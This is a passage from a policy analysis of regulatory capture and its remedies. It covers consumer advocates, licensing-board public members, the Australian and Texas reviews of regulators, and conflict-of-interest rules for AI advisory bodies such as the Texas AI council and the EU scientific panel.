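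A rule allowing removal only for cause, such as misconduct or neglect of duty, would have made both mass dismissals much harder. It would also protect members an industry had helped install, so its value depends on who holds the seats when it takes effect.

Nominations by outside bodies restrict the administrator's choice before appointments are made. Congress requires the EPA to choose a seven-member pesticide panel from 12 candidates, six nominated by the National Institutes of Health and six by the National Science Foundation. If only three of the 12 shared the administrator's views, at least four of the seven members would not. With 64 nominees for seven seats, an administrator can easily avoid that outcome. However, a short list gives the nominators much of the power, and one drawn up by trade associations would favour industry.

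Congress can also reserve seats for particular kinds of members, but loose wording weakens this protection. The clean air committee must include a physician. For 50 years that person was usually a lung or heart specialist or another doctor who had studied the effects of air pollution, until Zeldin chose the ophthalmologist Brian Joondeph (Joselow, 2026, *Eye Doctor Named to Air Pollution Advisory Board Draws Pushback*). The law on the EPA's chemicals committee is more specific about interests. The members announced in July had to include people from labour, public health, public interest groups and industry, among others (EPA, 2026), though the administrator still chooses who represents each interest.

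Party balance is common on US regulatory commissions, where Congress often limits how many members may belong to one party. It is less suitable for science advisers, because party membership is a poor guide to someone's opinion on a chemical's toxicity. It also offers little protection against an industry with allies in both parties, since an official could satisfy the rule by appointing a Democrat and a Republican who both work for its companies.

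## Consumer advocates in utility and insurance regulation

Legislators write appointment and conflict-of-interest rules to keep an industry's influence out of a public body. They can also create a paid position for someone to argue the public's side against the industry. Since the early 1970s, 33 US states have done this for utility customers, and Texas has also done it for insurance customers.

### Bringing in a third party

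*Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) makes the best-known argument for such a seat. It begins with an inspector who deals with the same factory for years. The inspector and the managers can learn to cooperate, with the managers fixing problems without a fight and the inspector overlooking an occasional honest mistake. But the managers also have time to win the inspector over. The usual remedies are to rotate inspectors, limit their discretion or make one agency responsible for several industries. These make capture harder but also discourage cooperation.

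Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a public interest group, such as an environmental organisation, all the information the regulator has, a place in the regulator's negotiations with a firm, and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. Suppose an inspector finds a leaking storage tank and agrees to ignore it. Normally the firm needs only the inspector's silence, but under this arrangement it has to win over the group as well, because the group has read the same inspection report and can sue. A corrupt inspector also has less to sell, because he can no longer promise that nobody will act on the report.

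The group needs all three rights. Without the report it would never learn about the leak, and without the right to sue it could only complain. It also needs some restraint. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that some forms of capture are desirable. For example, an inspector might overlook a paperwork violation if the factory replaces a dangerous machine that the law allows it to keep. A group that sued over every violation would prevent such bargains.

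The firm could capture the group too. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite would leave the group's position open to challenge, so that a rival could expose and replace a captured group. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a 1993 critique, calls their arguments "suggestive" but argues that they underestimate the many subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence. Ayres and Braithwaite also assume that rival groups exist and have the money to keep watch. Stigler's theory gives a reason to doubt that, since consumers with little at stake individually rarely organise. The US states avoided having to find a group by creating government offices to do the job, but those offices usually have no rival.

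### What an advocate does in a rate case

Most households cannot choose who runs the wires to their home, so a state commission limits what the electricity company may charge. In a rate case, the company asks for new prices and submits evidence of its costs. The commission decides which costs customers should pay and sets the allowed return on equity, the annual profit shareholders may earn on their investment. It also decides how much of the total households and businesses each pay.

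In *Perilous Proxies*, Stein (2012) calls the consumer's representative in these cases a "proxy advocate", a government agency whose job is to influence another agency. A proxy advocate takes one side in a policy dispute and leaves the decision to the commission, whereas an inspector general looks for fraud and an ombudsman handles complaints about officials without trying to change policy.

*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) describes a typical consumer advocate's office as having 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million in 2009. The governor appoints its head in 15 states, the attorney general does in seven, and the other 11 use other methods, such as appointment by a legislative committee. The advocate receives everything the company files with the commission, can call expert witnesses and cross-examine the company's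 witnesses, and can appeal to a state court.

The advocate's right to appeal makes its evidence hard to ignore. Commissioners must have a reasonable basis in the evidence for their decision and explain why they preferred one position to another, or a court may overturn the decision.

In 2006, for example, Commonwealth Edison asked the Illinois commission for an extra $337 million a year and a return of 11%. An expert hired by the state's consumer advocate, the Citizens Utility Board, used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%. The commissioners commented on the value of the advocate's approach and allowed 10.045%. They might have reached a similar figure anyway, so this case alone cannot prove that the advocate influenced them.

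An office with a dozen employees cannot contest everything. New Hampshire's advocate has said that it concentrates on cases that set important precedents or would be especially costly for customers. Advocates also work outside rate cases, and they told Katz and Schneider (2023) that working groups, legislative hearings and press conferences had become essential to their effectiveness. Advocates may persuade people in these settings, but those people generally don't have to answer them on the record.

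### The effect on utilities' profits

Fremeth and his co-authors examined all 1,349 major electricity rate reviews completed between 1980 and 2007, which involved 186 companies. Commissions specified a return on equity in 1,095 of them, and that return averaged 13.5%. The researchers adjusted for interest rates, fuel costs, party control of state government and other factors. They also adjusted for lasting differences between states, so their estimates depend mainly on the 16 states, including Texas, that created an advocate after 1980.

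The table applies their three main estimates to an invented company with $800 million of shareholders' equity and 400,000 customers.

| Comparison | Reduction in allowed return (percentage points) | Reduction in annual profit | Saving per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correcting for selection | 0.33 | $2.6 million | $6.60 |
| Correcting for which companies have rate reviews | 0.45 | $3.6 million | $9.00 |
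| Also correcting for which states create advocates | 0.83 | $6.6 million | $16.60 |

The company would earn $84 million a year at a return of 10.5%, so its profit would fall by about 4% under the middle estimate. That reduction is small for the company, but it is larger than the typical budget of an advocate's office, which covers every utility in the state.

The first correction is needed because companies usually decide when to ask for higher prices, and a company that expects a tough hearing may wait. In a given year, companies were 14 percentage points less likely to have a rate review if their state had an advocate. Companies expected to do well in more of the reviews that still took place, so a simple comparison understates the advocate's effect.

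The second correction deals with a harder problem. States choose whether to have an advocate, and Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) studied that choice in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*. Democratic governments were more likely to create advocates when they were less certain of re-election, apparently to protect their supporters if they lost power. States where fuel costs had risen faster were also more likely to create one. If voters in those states were already angry about their bills, commissioners might have reduced returns without any advocate.

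Fremeth and his co-authors used the presence of a state ombudsman to separate the advocate's effect from the state's politics. An ombudsman investigates complaints against government but takes no part in rate cases. They reasoned that states with an ombudsman tend to favour consumers and are therefore more likely to fund an advocate. But the same sympathy for consumers might influence commissioners directly, in which case the method would overstate the advocate's effect. The extra correction therefore makes the estimate of 0.83 look more trustworthy than it is.

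Timing is another possible problem. Twelve of the 16 states created their advocates between 1981 and 1984, shortly before allowed returns began a long national decline. The researchers adjusted for falling interest rates, which explain much of that decline, but they did not report a separate adjustment for each year, so some other national change could account for part of the effect. They also recorded only whether a state had an advocate, and they suggest that future studies measure what advocates did in each case.

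If returns are too low, investors may refuse to pay for new equipment, so lower returns are not always good for the public. In practice, though, returns may more often be too high. Synapse Energy's *Utility Returns on Equity* cites a University of California estimate that excessive returns cost US consumers an average of $7 billion a year. If that is roughly right, advocates have usually been right to push for lower returns but have had limited success.

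Advocates were also associated with a shift of costs from households to businesses, worth about $42 a year to the average household. For the average company in the study, the lower return saved a household only $6.12. The $42 estimate depends on three states that created advocates after 1990, and Fremeth and colleagues advise caution about it. If it is correct, advocates may help households most by shifting costs to other customers, which does not reduce the utility's influence.

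### Texas's two public counsels

Texas created its Office of Public Utility Counsel in 1983. The governor appoints its head with the state Senate's consent. The office's lawyers can intervene in rate cases on behalf of households and small businesses, demand evidence from the company and challenge the commission's decisions in court. A provision that Stein quotes also lets them represent a single household or small business whose complaint the commission has not resolved. Colorado's law forbids its consumer counsel from doing this.

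The Texas Office of Public Insurance Counsel (OPIC) has been an independent agency since 1991. Its staff review insurance rates, rules and policy forms. They can comment, file formal objections or intervene as a party in rate hearings, and they recommend legislation.

These powers are most useful when there are hearings to take part in. Birny Birnbaum, an economist who worked with OPIC in its early years, told InsuranceNewsNet's *The Fighter* that OPIC was "really active" then in industry-wide cases on car and home insurance. He was often the only expert witness. Where insurers can raise prices without a hearing, an advocate has fewer chances to put evidence on the record.

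In 2008 the staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission, which reviews Texas agencies, recommended abolishing OPIC and putting a consumer representative inside the Texas Department of Insurance, the agency OPIC was meant to challenge. Insurance Journal (2008) reported that OPIC's director objected and the commission declined to support the plan. The plan might have avoided some duplicated work, but it would have made the consumer's representative an employee of the regulator. Such an employee could still have advised the insurance commissioner, but would probably not have taken the commissioner to court.

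A public advocate is more likely to be abolished than bribed. Fremeth and his co-authors knew of no state that had dismantled its utility advocate, but Stein notes that several federal advocates created in the 1970s were short-lived. Stein concludes that state advocates are more effective when they are independent of politicians, but that federal advocates do better when they are accountable to the consumers they represent. An advocate without close ties to either politicians or consumers may have nobody to defend it when an industry wants it abolished.

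### Consumer representatives at the insurance commissioners' association

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, writes model laws that many states adopt. AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, points out that the association is not a public body and is not subject to open meetings laws. The association pays for some consumer representatives to attend its meetings. Because they come from outside groups, the programme is closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal than a government office is, but the representatives have far fewer rights than Ayres and Braithwaite wanted.

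Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor who had been one of these representatives, compares the programme with OPIC in *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs* (2014). He classes OPIC as a proxy advocate and the association's programme as "tripartite", because it supports groups outside government. Other tripartite programmes reimburse consumer groups for the cost of taking part in a case, or require regulators to have a consumer panel.

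As Moss and Carpenter summarise his analysis, such programmes work best when the consumer representatives focus on a shared purpose and their organisations combine legitimacy with expertise. A government office with one head and a defined group of clients should stay focused more easily than a collection of groups, each with its own concerns. Outside groups may have a better claim to speak for consumers, since no governor appointed them. These different strengths may be one reason to use both. In their introduction to the part of *The Possibility of Preventing Capture* that contains his chapter, Carpenter and Moss (2013) report that he thought combining the two most successful forms could be especially effective.

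Birnbaum's career allows a rough comparison of the two roles. After his work with OPIC he spent three years as chief economist of the Texas Department of Insurance, and in 1999 he became a funded representative at the association. He almost certainly had the expertise he needed. Yet in 2008 he complained that the association had invited no consumer organisations to a meeting on the future of state insurance regulation (PropertyCasualty360, 2008). The following year he said he was giving up the role because insurers had an overwhelming advantage in people and money. PropertyCasualty360's *Do Consumers Get a Fair Shake at NAIC* (2009) was sympathetic, but described the association's willingness to pay its critics as a sign of good faith.

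Birnbaum evidently went back, because he was still a representative when the association drafted guidance on insurers' use of AI. He pushed for rules against proxy discrimination, in which an insurer uses an apparently neutral fact, such as a credit record, as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators defend close relationships with industry* quotes one of the regulators involved, who described the resulting bulletin as a consensus document and "not the last word, just the next word". Birnbaum criticised the association's lack of progress. ThinkAdvisor's *Birny Birnbaum Gives Up NAIC Consumer Rep Role* (2024) reports that he left that year, after 25 years, because he no longer felt his work there was doing much good.

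He was a committed campaigner, and regulators may have rejected some of his proposals for good reasons. But the difference between his two roles is consistent with the evidence from utility regulation. In Texas he testified as an expert witness in formal proceedings, while at the association he could speak but the commissioners did not have to act on what he said.

### Features that make an advocate effective

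The duty to answer an advocate seems to matter most. Fremeth and his co-authors warn that their results may not apply in Britain, where the government set up consumer bodies on the American model, with substantial resources and procedural rights. British regulators have a much weaker obligation to base decisions on evidence and give reasons, so they can more easily disregard what those bodies tell them. But nobody seems to have tested the two systems against each other, and the US study cannot separate the effect of the duty to answer from the effects of staff, money and access to data.

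Those other features are still important. An advocate who cannot see a company's figures has to argue from the company's summary, and an advocate without staff may not have time to check the figures. Formal independence makes it easier for an advocate to contradict the regulator in public.

The advocate also needs clearly defined clients, because "consumers" can include very large companies. In Ontario, large industrial and commercial users dominated consumer representation before the energy regulator, according to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016). These users have good reason to oppose high electricity prices, but they also want households to pay a larger share of the bill.

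The Texas AI council has no consumer seat. Adding one would not by itself bring most of these advantages, because the council does not decide contested cases, so a consumer member would have no ruling to appeal.

### Public members of licensing boards

Legislatures have tried a simpler way to represent the public on the boards that license doctors, nurses, engineers and other workers, which is to reserve a few seats for people from outside the profession. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor, has identified 1,790 licensing boards in the United States. *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2024) reports that medical professionals dominate every state medical board except Rhode Island's.

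Public members have something that advocates lack, a vote. But their position is weaker in other ways.

| | State utility advocate | Representative at the insurance association | Public member of a medical board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Argue for consumers | Argue for consumers | Help decide cases |
| Vote | No | No | Yes, usually in a minority |
| Own expert staff | Yes | Only if the member's group has them | No, shares the board's staff |
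| Can appeal the decision | Yes | No | Not normally |

A public member has no client and is not instructed to oppose the profession. The member usually has to rely on colleagues to explain whether a doctor's treatment was reasonable. The FDA's consumer representatives also vote alongside specialists.

Law and Hansen (2010), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, tested whether public members make medical boards stricter. They measured disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors at 65 boards in 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003. Comparing each board with itself over time, they found that the share of public members had no statistically significant effect on how often boards removed licences, restricted them or imposed other penalties.

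Boards that became fully independent of other state departments took 1.66 more disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors, an increase of almost a quarter over the average. Each additional employee per 1,000 doctors was associated with another 0.28 actions. These results suggest that independence and more staff increase discipline more than adding another outsider to the board does.

The study does not show that public members are useless. They held between 10% and 30% of the seats on most boards and a majority on none, so the study could not observe what a public majority would do. Law and Hansen also understood that boards usually needed near-unanimity, and thought this might give a minority real influence. But if a penalty needs near-unanimity, a public member can block it more easily than impose it, and a few reluctant doctors can block it too.

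An earlier study by Dolan and Urban, covering 1960 to 1977, found that boards with more public participation disciplined doctors more often. Law and Hansen suggest several reasons for the difference. Doctors faced little public scrutiny in that period, so outsiders may have had more to add, whereas by the 1990s lawsuits, consumer groups and insurers were already pressing boards to be stricter. Dolan and Urban also did not compare each board with itself over time, so states that appointed more public members may have been stricter to begin with.

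There is less evidence on entry rules, which Stigler expected professions to use to protect themselves from competition. Law and Hansen did not test whether public members relax these rules. They note that capture could persist in entry rules even if discipline improved, and cite doctors' continued reluctance to recognise foreign qualifications.

More recently, Allensworth and Gallagher examined five years of decisions by Tennessee's medical board and found that it often let doctors keep practising after serious misconduct, such as trading drugs for sex or selling forged prescriptions. Public Citizen's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* found that Ohio's board took serious action at almost 11 times the rate of the board in neighbouring Indiana. Medical professionals hold a majority on both boards, so that alone cannot explain the gap.

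Allensworth and Gallagher attribute the leniency partly to loyalty among colleagues and partly to a lack of training. Board members are busy volunteers who receive less guidance on the law than a jury does. Britain used a similar system until scandals in the medical profession led to reform in the early 2000s. A separate tribunal now hears serious cases. It includes legal and lay members and uses published standards to choose penalties. Allensworth and Gallagher examined two years of its decisions and conclude that it treats major misconduct more severely and more appropriately than Tennessee's board does.

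The comparison cannot isolate the effect of lay members, because the two countries' health systems differ and Britain changed the membership, the training and the standards together. If clearer standards and legal expertise explain most of the difference between the countries, adding one more untrained member of the public to an American board would change very little.

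## Outside review of regulators in Australia and Texas

In Britain a separate tribunal now decides the most serious cases against doctors. Legislators can instead leave a regulator's powers alone and have outsiders examine its work at set intervals. Australia created a body to do this for its financial regulators in 2021, and Texas has reviewed its state agencies this way since 1977. Officials know in advance that these reviews are coming, whereas the reviews of how Silicon Valley Bank was supervised began only after the bank failed.

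### Why a second reviewer changes an official's incentives

*The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) describes a firm, an agency that supervises it, and a Congress that sets the firm's payments but depends on the agency for information. In a 1988 version of the paper, the agency sometimes finds proof of whether the firm's costs are high or low. Its officials can hide this proof but cannot forge it.

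Suppose a firm can do a job for $90 million. Congress thinks the cost could be as high as $100 million and pays that much. An official who knows the true cost can save the public $10 million by reporting it, so the official's silence is worth $10 million to the firm. The firm can share some of that gain, perhaps by offering the official a job later. But favours are an inefficient form of payment, because they carry legal risks and most people would rather have money. If every dollar of benefit to the official costs the firm $20, the official can gain at most 5% of what the silence is worth.

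Laffont and Tirole conclude that Congress must reward the official by at least that amount for reporting the truth. The condition below simplifies theirs and adds the possibility that someone else uncovers the secret. Honesty pays only if

s + qL ≥ kR

R is the value of the official's silence to the firm, and k is the share of that value the firm can pass on. The official's reward for reporting is s. If the official stays silent, q is the chance that someone else exposes the concealment, and L is what the official loses if that happens.

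If R is $10 million and k is 0.05, the official gains $500,000 by staying silent. If there is no reward for reporting and exposure would cost the official $1 million in lost earnings and reputation, q must be at least 0.5 to offset this gain. When an agency only assesses itself, q is close to zero because the people who would have to expose the secret are the ones keeping it. Congress would then need to offer a reward of about $500,000.

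Legislators can also change the other terms. Banning officials from working for the industry reduces k, because it removes one way for the firm to pay them. Laffont and Tirole recommend reducing R by giving firms less to gain from an official's silence, though in their model this also weakens firms' incentive to cut costs.

The second reviewer can be useful even if it is self-interested. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that dividing regulatory tasks among several self-interested regulators can reduce each one's freedom to do harmful favours, and that competition between them makes collusion easier to prevent. The paper models regulators who share the work rather than one who checks another, but the reasoning is similar.

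However, it matters what the second party wants. In one of Laffont and Tirole's examples, people living near a polluting plant want it to produce less. They gain when the agency hides proof that the plant's costs are high, because Congress then orders less output. The firm gains when the agency hides proof that costs are low. Both can therefore benefit from an uninformed Congress, and in the model the firm keeps more profit when the residents have more influence. That result depends on the assumption that Congress cannot close the plant, but it is still a reason not to assume that every opponent of an industry will expose what its regulator hides.

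All of this assumes that officials know they have something to hide. Kwak's bank supervisors sincerely believed that lighter rules served the public, and a higher chance of exposure will not change the behaviour of officials like them. An outside reviewer might still notice what they had missed, but only if the reviewer doesn't share their outlook.

### The Hayne commission and a new authority

Australia has two main financial regulators. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) polices how financial firms treat their customers, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds. In 2018 a royal commission led by Kenneth Hayne, a retired High Court judge, investigated misconduct in the industry. Banks had charged customers, including some who had died, for advice they never received.

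Hayne thought the regulators had been too ready to negotiate with the banks. ASIC usually looked for a solution the bank would accept and rarely went to court, and APRA never went to court. In 2019 he recommended a permanent authority, "independent of Government", to assess both regulators and report on each every two years, according to a passage quoted by Coalition (Liberal and National) senators.

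Parliament created the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority two years later. InvestorDaily's *Bill to deliver regular reviews of ASIC and APRA passes* describes it as a body of three independent appointees whose reports go before Parliament. ASIC and APRA must cooperate with them. The members cannot give either regulator orders, and they may not assess particular enforcement decisions or complaints.

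That last restriction makes capture harder to find, because the evidence usually lies in particular decisions, such as a regulator dropping a case after meeting a bank. International nuclear peer reviewers missed such evidence in Japan when they concentrated on the regulator's general arrangements. The authority's task is to judge "effectiveness and capability", so its members don't have to look for capture.

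The FRAA's first report, on ASIC, came out in August 2022. Garaca Djurdjevic (2022), in *FRAA says ASIC 'generally effective' but highlights need for 'cultural shift'*, reports that the report made four recommendations. The reviewers examined how ASIC set priorities, monitored firms and issued licences, but not how it enforced the law, which was the subject of Hayne's main complaint. A second report, in 2023, covered APRA and concentrated on its supervision of pension funds.

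A Senate committee did investigate ASIC's enforcement and concluded in 2024 that ASIC had comprehensively failed. The committee's chairman belonged to the opposition, so he had a political reason to be harsh. But the committee's verdict is compatible with the authority's, because a regulator can plan and license competently and still be reluctant to take banks to court. The choice of topics probably influenced the authority's verdict as much as its members' independence did.

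The members were also close to the industry. The first chairman, Nicholas Moore, had been chief executive of Macquarie Group, a large investment bank that both agencies regulate. His experience of being regulated was useful for the job, but one would also expect cultural capture in someone with that background, and a panel of three has little room for a different view.

### From two years to five

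In its 2023 budget, before the authority had completed a second round of reviews, the government announced that it wanted reviews every five years instead of every two. The Parliamentary Library's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Strengthening Financial Systems and Other Measures) Bill 2025* explains that the bill also allowed the authority to have no members between reviews. The bill became law in December 2025.

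The Australian Government (2026) gave three reasons for reviewing the regulators less often: each review could be more comprehensive, the regulators would have time to act on one set of findings before the next, and reviews cost money. Labor and Greens senators accepted the first, according to Financial Newswire's *Govt, Green Senators back less oversight of ASIC, APRA*. The second is reasonable too, because if ASIC needs three years to replace its computer systems, a review after two years will mostly find unfinished work.

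Critics replied that problems could now go unnoticed for five years. The Parliamentary Library reports that the Governance Institute of Australia would have accepted an interval of three years at most. Coalition Senators pointed to the recent failure of two investment schemes, Shield and First Guardian, in which more than 12,000 people had lost over $1 billion of retirement savings. In *Second reading for Treasury Laws Bill*, Scamps noted that the Senate inquiry into ASIC's enforcement had asked the government to abandon the change.

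One critic, the Financial Services Council, called the change a "watering down" of Hayne's recommendations. The Council represents fund managers and pension funds that the two agencies regulate. An industry does not always want a weaker check on its regulators, because reviewers can also criticise a regulator for being slow, inconsistent or too demanding.

The incentive model partly supports the critics. Suppose a reviewer finds half of what officials conceal, and an official who hides something today will leave in two years. A review every two years is certain to happen before the official leaves, so q is 0.5, just enough to make honesty the better choice in the earlier example. With a review every five years, the chance of one happening in time is two in five, and q falls to 0.2. Even a reviewer who found everything would raise q only to 0.4, still below the 0.5 needed. An official who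 still risked disgrace after leaving would have more reason to be honest than these figures suggest.

The Financial Regulator Assessment Authority must now assess both regulators by 30 June 2028 and every five financial years after that. If it takes until the 2028 deadline, ASIC will have gone almost six years between reports. The government has not yet appointed the panel for the next assessments, and the authority's secretariat is inside the Treasury, the department responsible for both regulators.

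### How Texas decides whether an agency should survive

Texas has a much more forceful form of review. Many of its agencies have an expiry date in law, and an agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission examines each agency before its date arrives. It consists of five senators, five representatives and two members of the public, with a permanent staff. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) sets out the process:

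1. The agency evaluates itself against criteria in the Sunset Act and submits a report, which the commission publishes.
2. The commission's staff check that report, study the agency and invite comments. They keep comments confidential at this stage, then publish their own findings and recommendations.
3. The commission holds a public hearing, at which the agency responds and anyone may testify, and later votes on what to recommend.
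4. Legislators consider a bill based on the recommendations. They can change it, pass it or let the agency expire, in which case it has up to a year to wind up its business.

The review begins with a self-assessment, as the health evaluations did, but the Texas reviewers have strong powers to check it. They can attend an agency's closed meetings, read its files, including legal advice, and compel witnesses to testify. An investigator looking for capture would need these powers.

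| | Australia's assessment authority | Texas Sunset Advisory Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Three appointees | Ten legislators and two public members |
| Bodies covered | Two financial regulators | 134 agencies and other entities |
| Usual interval | Five years, previously two | 12 years |
| Access to evidence | Regulators must cooperate | Subpoenas, closed meetings and privileged files |
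| After a bad report | Regulators decide what to change, under pressure from ministers and Parliament | Legislators must act if the agency is to continue |

The commission reports that it has reviewed 603 agencies and programmes since 1977, and that Texas has abolished 42 and merged 54. Legislators have adopted 80% of its recommended changes to the law since 2001. That is a good record of influence, but the figures are the commission's own and do not show whether its recommendations were wise. An adviser who recommends only what legislators already want can also have a high adoption rate.

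### Conflicts of interest and the standard provisions

None of the criteria in the Sunset Act mentions regulatory capture. The closest is the extent to which an agency makes and enforces rules on its employees' potential conflicts of interest. This criterion doesn't expressly cover board members, who often have closer ties to an industry than the staff do.

Reviewers must also ask whether an agency could protect the public with less restrictive methods. For licensing boards, they consider whether market forces or private certification could replace the licence. These questions are suited to detecting the kind of capture Stigler described. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, sunset reviews led Texas to drop 68 types of licence, registration and permit, including those for cemetery brokers and guard dog trainers. The criteria are less helpful for detecting corrosive capture, because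 they don't require reviewers to ask directly whether an industry has persuaded a regulator to be lenient.

The commission covers some of this ground with standard provisions that it recommends for most agencies. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Across-the-Board Policies* lists eight, of which these bear most directly on capture:

- As close as possible to one-third of a board's members should represent the general public.
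- Board members and senior staff should not have certain ties to trade associations, and neither board members nor the agency's chief lawyer should be lobbyists.
- Boards should hear public testimony on matters they are responsible for.
- Board members should receive training and review the material every year.

In January 2023, for example, the Sunset Advisory Commission (2023) considered applying the public membership requirement to the Lavaca-Navidad River Authority, which manages water in part of south-east Texas.

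The rule on trade associations and lobbying has a clear purpose, because a board member who also works for an industry group has two employers with different interests. There is less reason to rely on the public seats, given Law and Hansen's results for medical boards.

### When legislators listened and when they did not

The Sunset Advisory Commission considers its 2018–19 review of the Texas Alcoholic Beverage Commission a success. At the time, Texas regulated alcohol under laws that had hardly changed since 1935. After the review, legislators cut the number of licences and permits from 75 to 36, put beer and ale under one set of rules, and let small brewers sell beer to take away. Fewer permits make it easier for small companies to enter the market. The commission says the review also strengthened the agency's ability to regulate an influential industry.

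It adds that officials and people in the industry praised the changes. The praise could mean the reforms were sensible, but companies also received lower taxes on malt drinks, so their approval is weak evidence that the agency became more independent of them.

The reviewers found that the Texas Lottery Commission's members had often been passive in critical matters. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset During the 89th Legislature* says the reviewers recommended, among other things, a formal process for settling doubts about the agency's legal authority. In 2025 legislators passed neither of the two bills written to carry out the recommendations. They let the agency expire and gave the lottery to the state's general licensing department under a separate law that included many of the reviewers' proposals.

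Legislators more plainly disregarded advice about industry influence at the Railroad Commission, which despite its name regulates oil and gas. Voters elect its three commissioners, who can accept campaign money from the companies they regulate. In 2013 the Sunset Commission recommended banning contributions from companies with cases before the commissioners and limiting when commissioners could raise money. The legislature did not pass the bill containing these changes, but it kept the agency in existence.

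Texas could hardly stop regulating oil and gas, so the threat of abolishing its regulator meant little. In the model, an agency loses little from a bad review when everyone knows it will survive. Abolition is a more credible threat to a body the state could do without, such as an advisory council.

### Whether sunset review reaches the Texas council

The Sunset Act applies only to entities that legislators expressly make subject to it. Chapter 554 does not do this for the Texas AI council, and the commission's list of 134 entities leaves it out. The Texas Legislative Council's *New, Renamed, and Abolished State Governmental Entities* (2025) gives no expiry date for the AI council, although it gives one for several other bodies created in the same session. One of these, the Texas Advanced Nuclear Energy Office, also has the job of promoting an industry and will close in 2035 unless legislators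 renew it.

The council might still come under review through its host, the Department of Information Resources (DIR), because the Sunset Commission reviews an agency's advisory committees along with the agency. The last review of DIR led legislators to change several of its committees. But the act defines an advisory committee as one "whose primary function is to advise a state agency", and the council probably does not qualify because its formal reports go to the legislature. Chapter 2110's rule on balanced membership may not apply to the council for the same reason.

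The commission reviewed DIR in 2025 and will not do so again until 2037, 11 years after the council's law took effect. Even if the council did qualify, its members' first four-year terms would probably end long before that review. The commission's staff could still examine how DIR runs the sandbox and supports the council, but that would not be a review of the council's own advice.

House Bill 149 also requires the commission to assess, in its sunset reviews, how agencies use AI and how they oversee its use by people under their jurisdiction. Legislators did not extend these reviews to the new body that advises on AI in state government.

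Another section of the Sunset Act could have exposed the council's lack of conflict-of-interest rules at the start. It requires the commission to check bills that would create a state agency or an agency's advisory committee, and to consider whether they contain "adequate protection against conflicts of interest". The commission sends its comments to the bill's author and the committee chairman only on request. It is also doubtful that the duty covered House Bill 149, since the council may be neither an agency nor an advisory committee under the act's definitions.

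A separate law limits how long some advisory bodies last, and the Texas Legislative Council notes that this law may apply to some of the new entities. If it applied to the AI council, the AI body could expire without anyone examining its work.

Legislators could close this gap with a later bill that makes the council subject to the Sunset Act. The reviewers could then demand drafts and correspondence that an outside investigator might not obtain under the public information law. They would still need criteria that mentioned capture and a review date much earlier than 2037. The council would also have to be active, because the commission may exempt an agency from review if it has been inactive for the preceding two years.

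### Who reviews the reviewers?

An industry that can capture a regulator may also be able to capture its reviewers. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants what is best for society, but admit that this is an oversimplification because interest groups influence its members too. They call the assumption a first step towards a more general theory.

The Sunset Act bars people from the Sunset Commission's two public seats if they or their spouses work for a business regulated by an agency under review, or own more than 10% of one. It also bars lobbyists for interests connected with those agencies. It has no equivalent rule for the commission's ten legislators, who are subject to general ethics law but may receive campaign contributions from the same industries. The commission can also accept gifts from charities to pay for its work. It must accept them in a public meeting and record the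 donor's name and the purpose, but a company could give the charity the money first.

An imperfect reviewer can still be useful if its weaknesses differ from the regulator's. Suppose an industry has a 40% chance of capturing a regulator and the same chance of capturing its reviewer. If these outcomes are independent, the chance that it captures both is 16%. If it influences both through the same governor or party, the chance could be close to 40%, and the reviewer would add very little. The number of bodies therefore matters less than whether different people appoint and pay them.

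The governments that create a reviewer can also weaken it without capturing it. Australia's authority has lost its two-year schedule and is no longer required to have members. The Texas Legislature can change the sunset schedule in any session, and it controls most of the commission's funding.

In both places, though, politicians would have to act in public to reduce the reviews. The Australian government needed a bill to do so, and it had to answer hostile submissions and a dissenting report from opposition senators. At the New York Fed, by contrast, Dudley could leave the Beim report in draft without anyone's permission.

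## Advisory bodies on AI and their conflict rules

The Texas council has no members yet, but other bodies that advise on AI do, and they differ on whether members may work for AI companies. The European Union bars AI company employees from its scientific panel, the United Nations has appointed a few to its own, and US President Donald Trump has filled his science council with technology executives and investors.

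### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models in the EU's AI Act of 2024, with advice from a scientific panel. The panel's members can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, advise it on which models need stricter rules, and help design tests. The Commission announced the first 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

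The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the conditions for membership of the scientific panel. The Commission chooses members through a public call, for renewable two-year terms. During their term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to meet this condition from the date they applied.

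Members must also declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including relevant interests of close family, and update the declaration when their circumstances change. The Commission publishes the declarations, whereas the FDA keeps its advisers' forms confidential. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs with the Commission's research centre, finds and manages conflicts. The Commission can keep members off a task if they have a conflict, and the AI Office can dismiss members who break the rules.

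These rules bar current jobs and contracts but set no cooling-off period, so the Commission could appoint Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024. They do not expressly bar members from owning shares in an AI company or taking a research grant that a company pays to their university. Members would have to declare such an interest if it might compromise their independence, and the Commission would then decide what to do about it.

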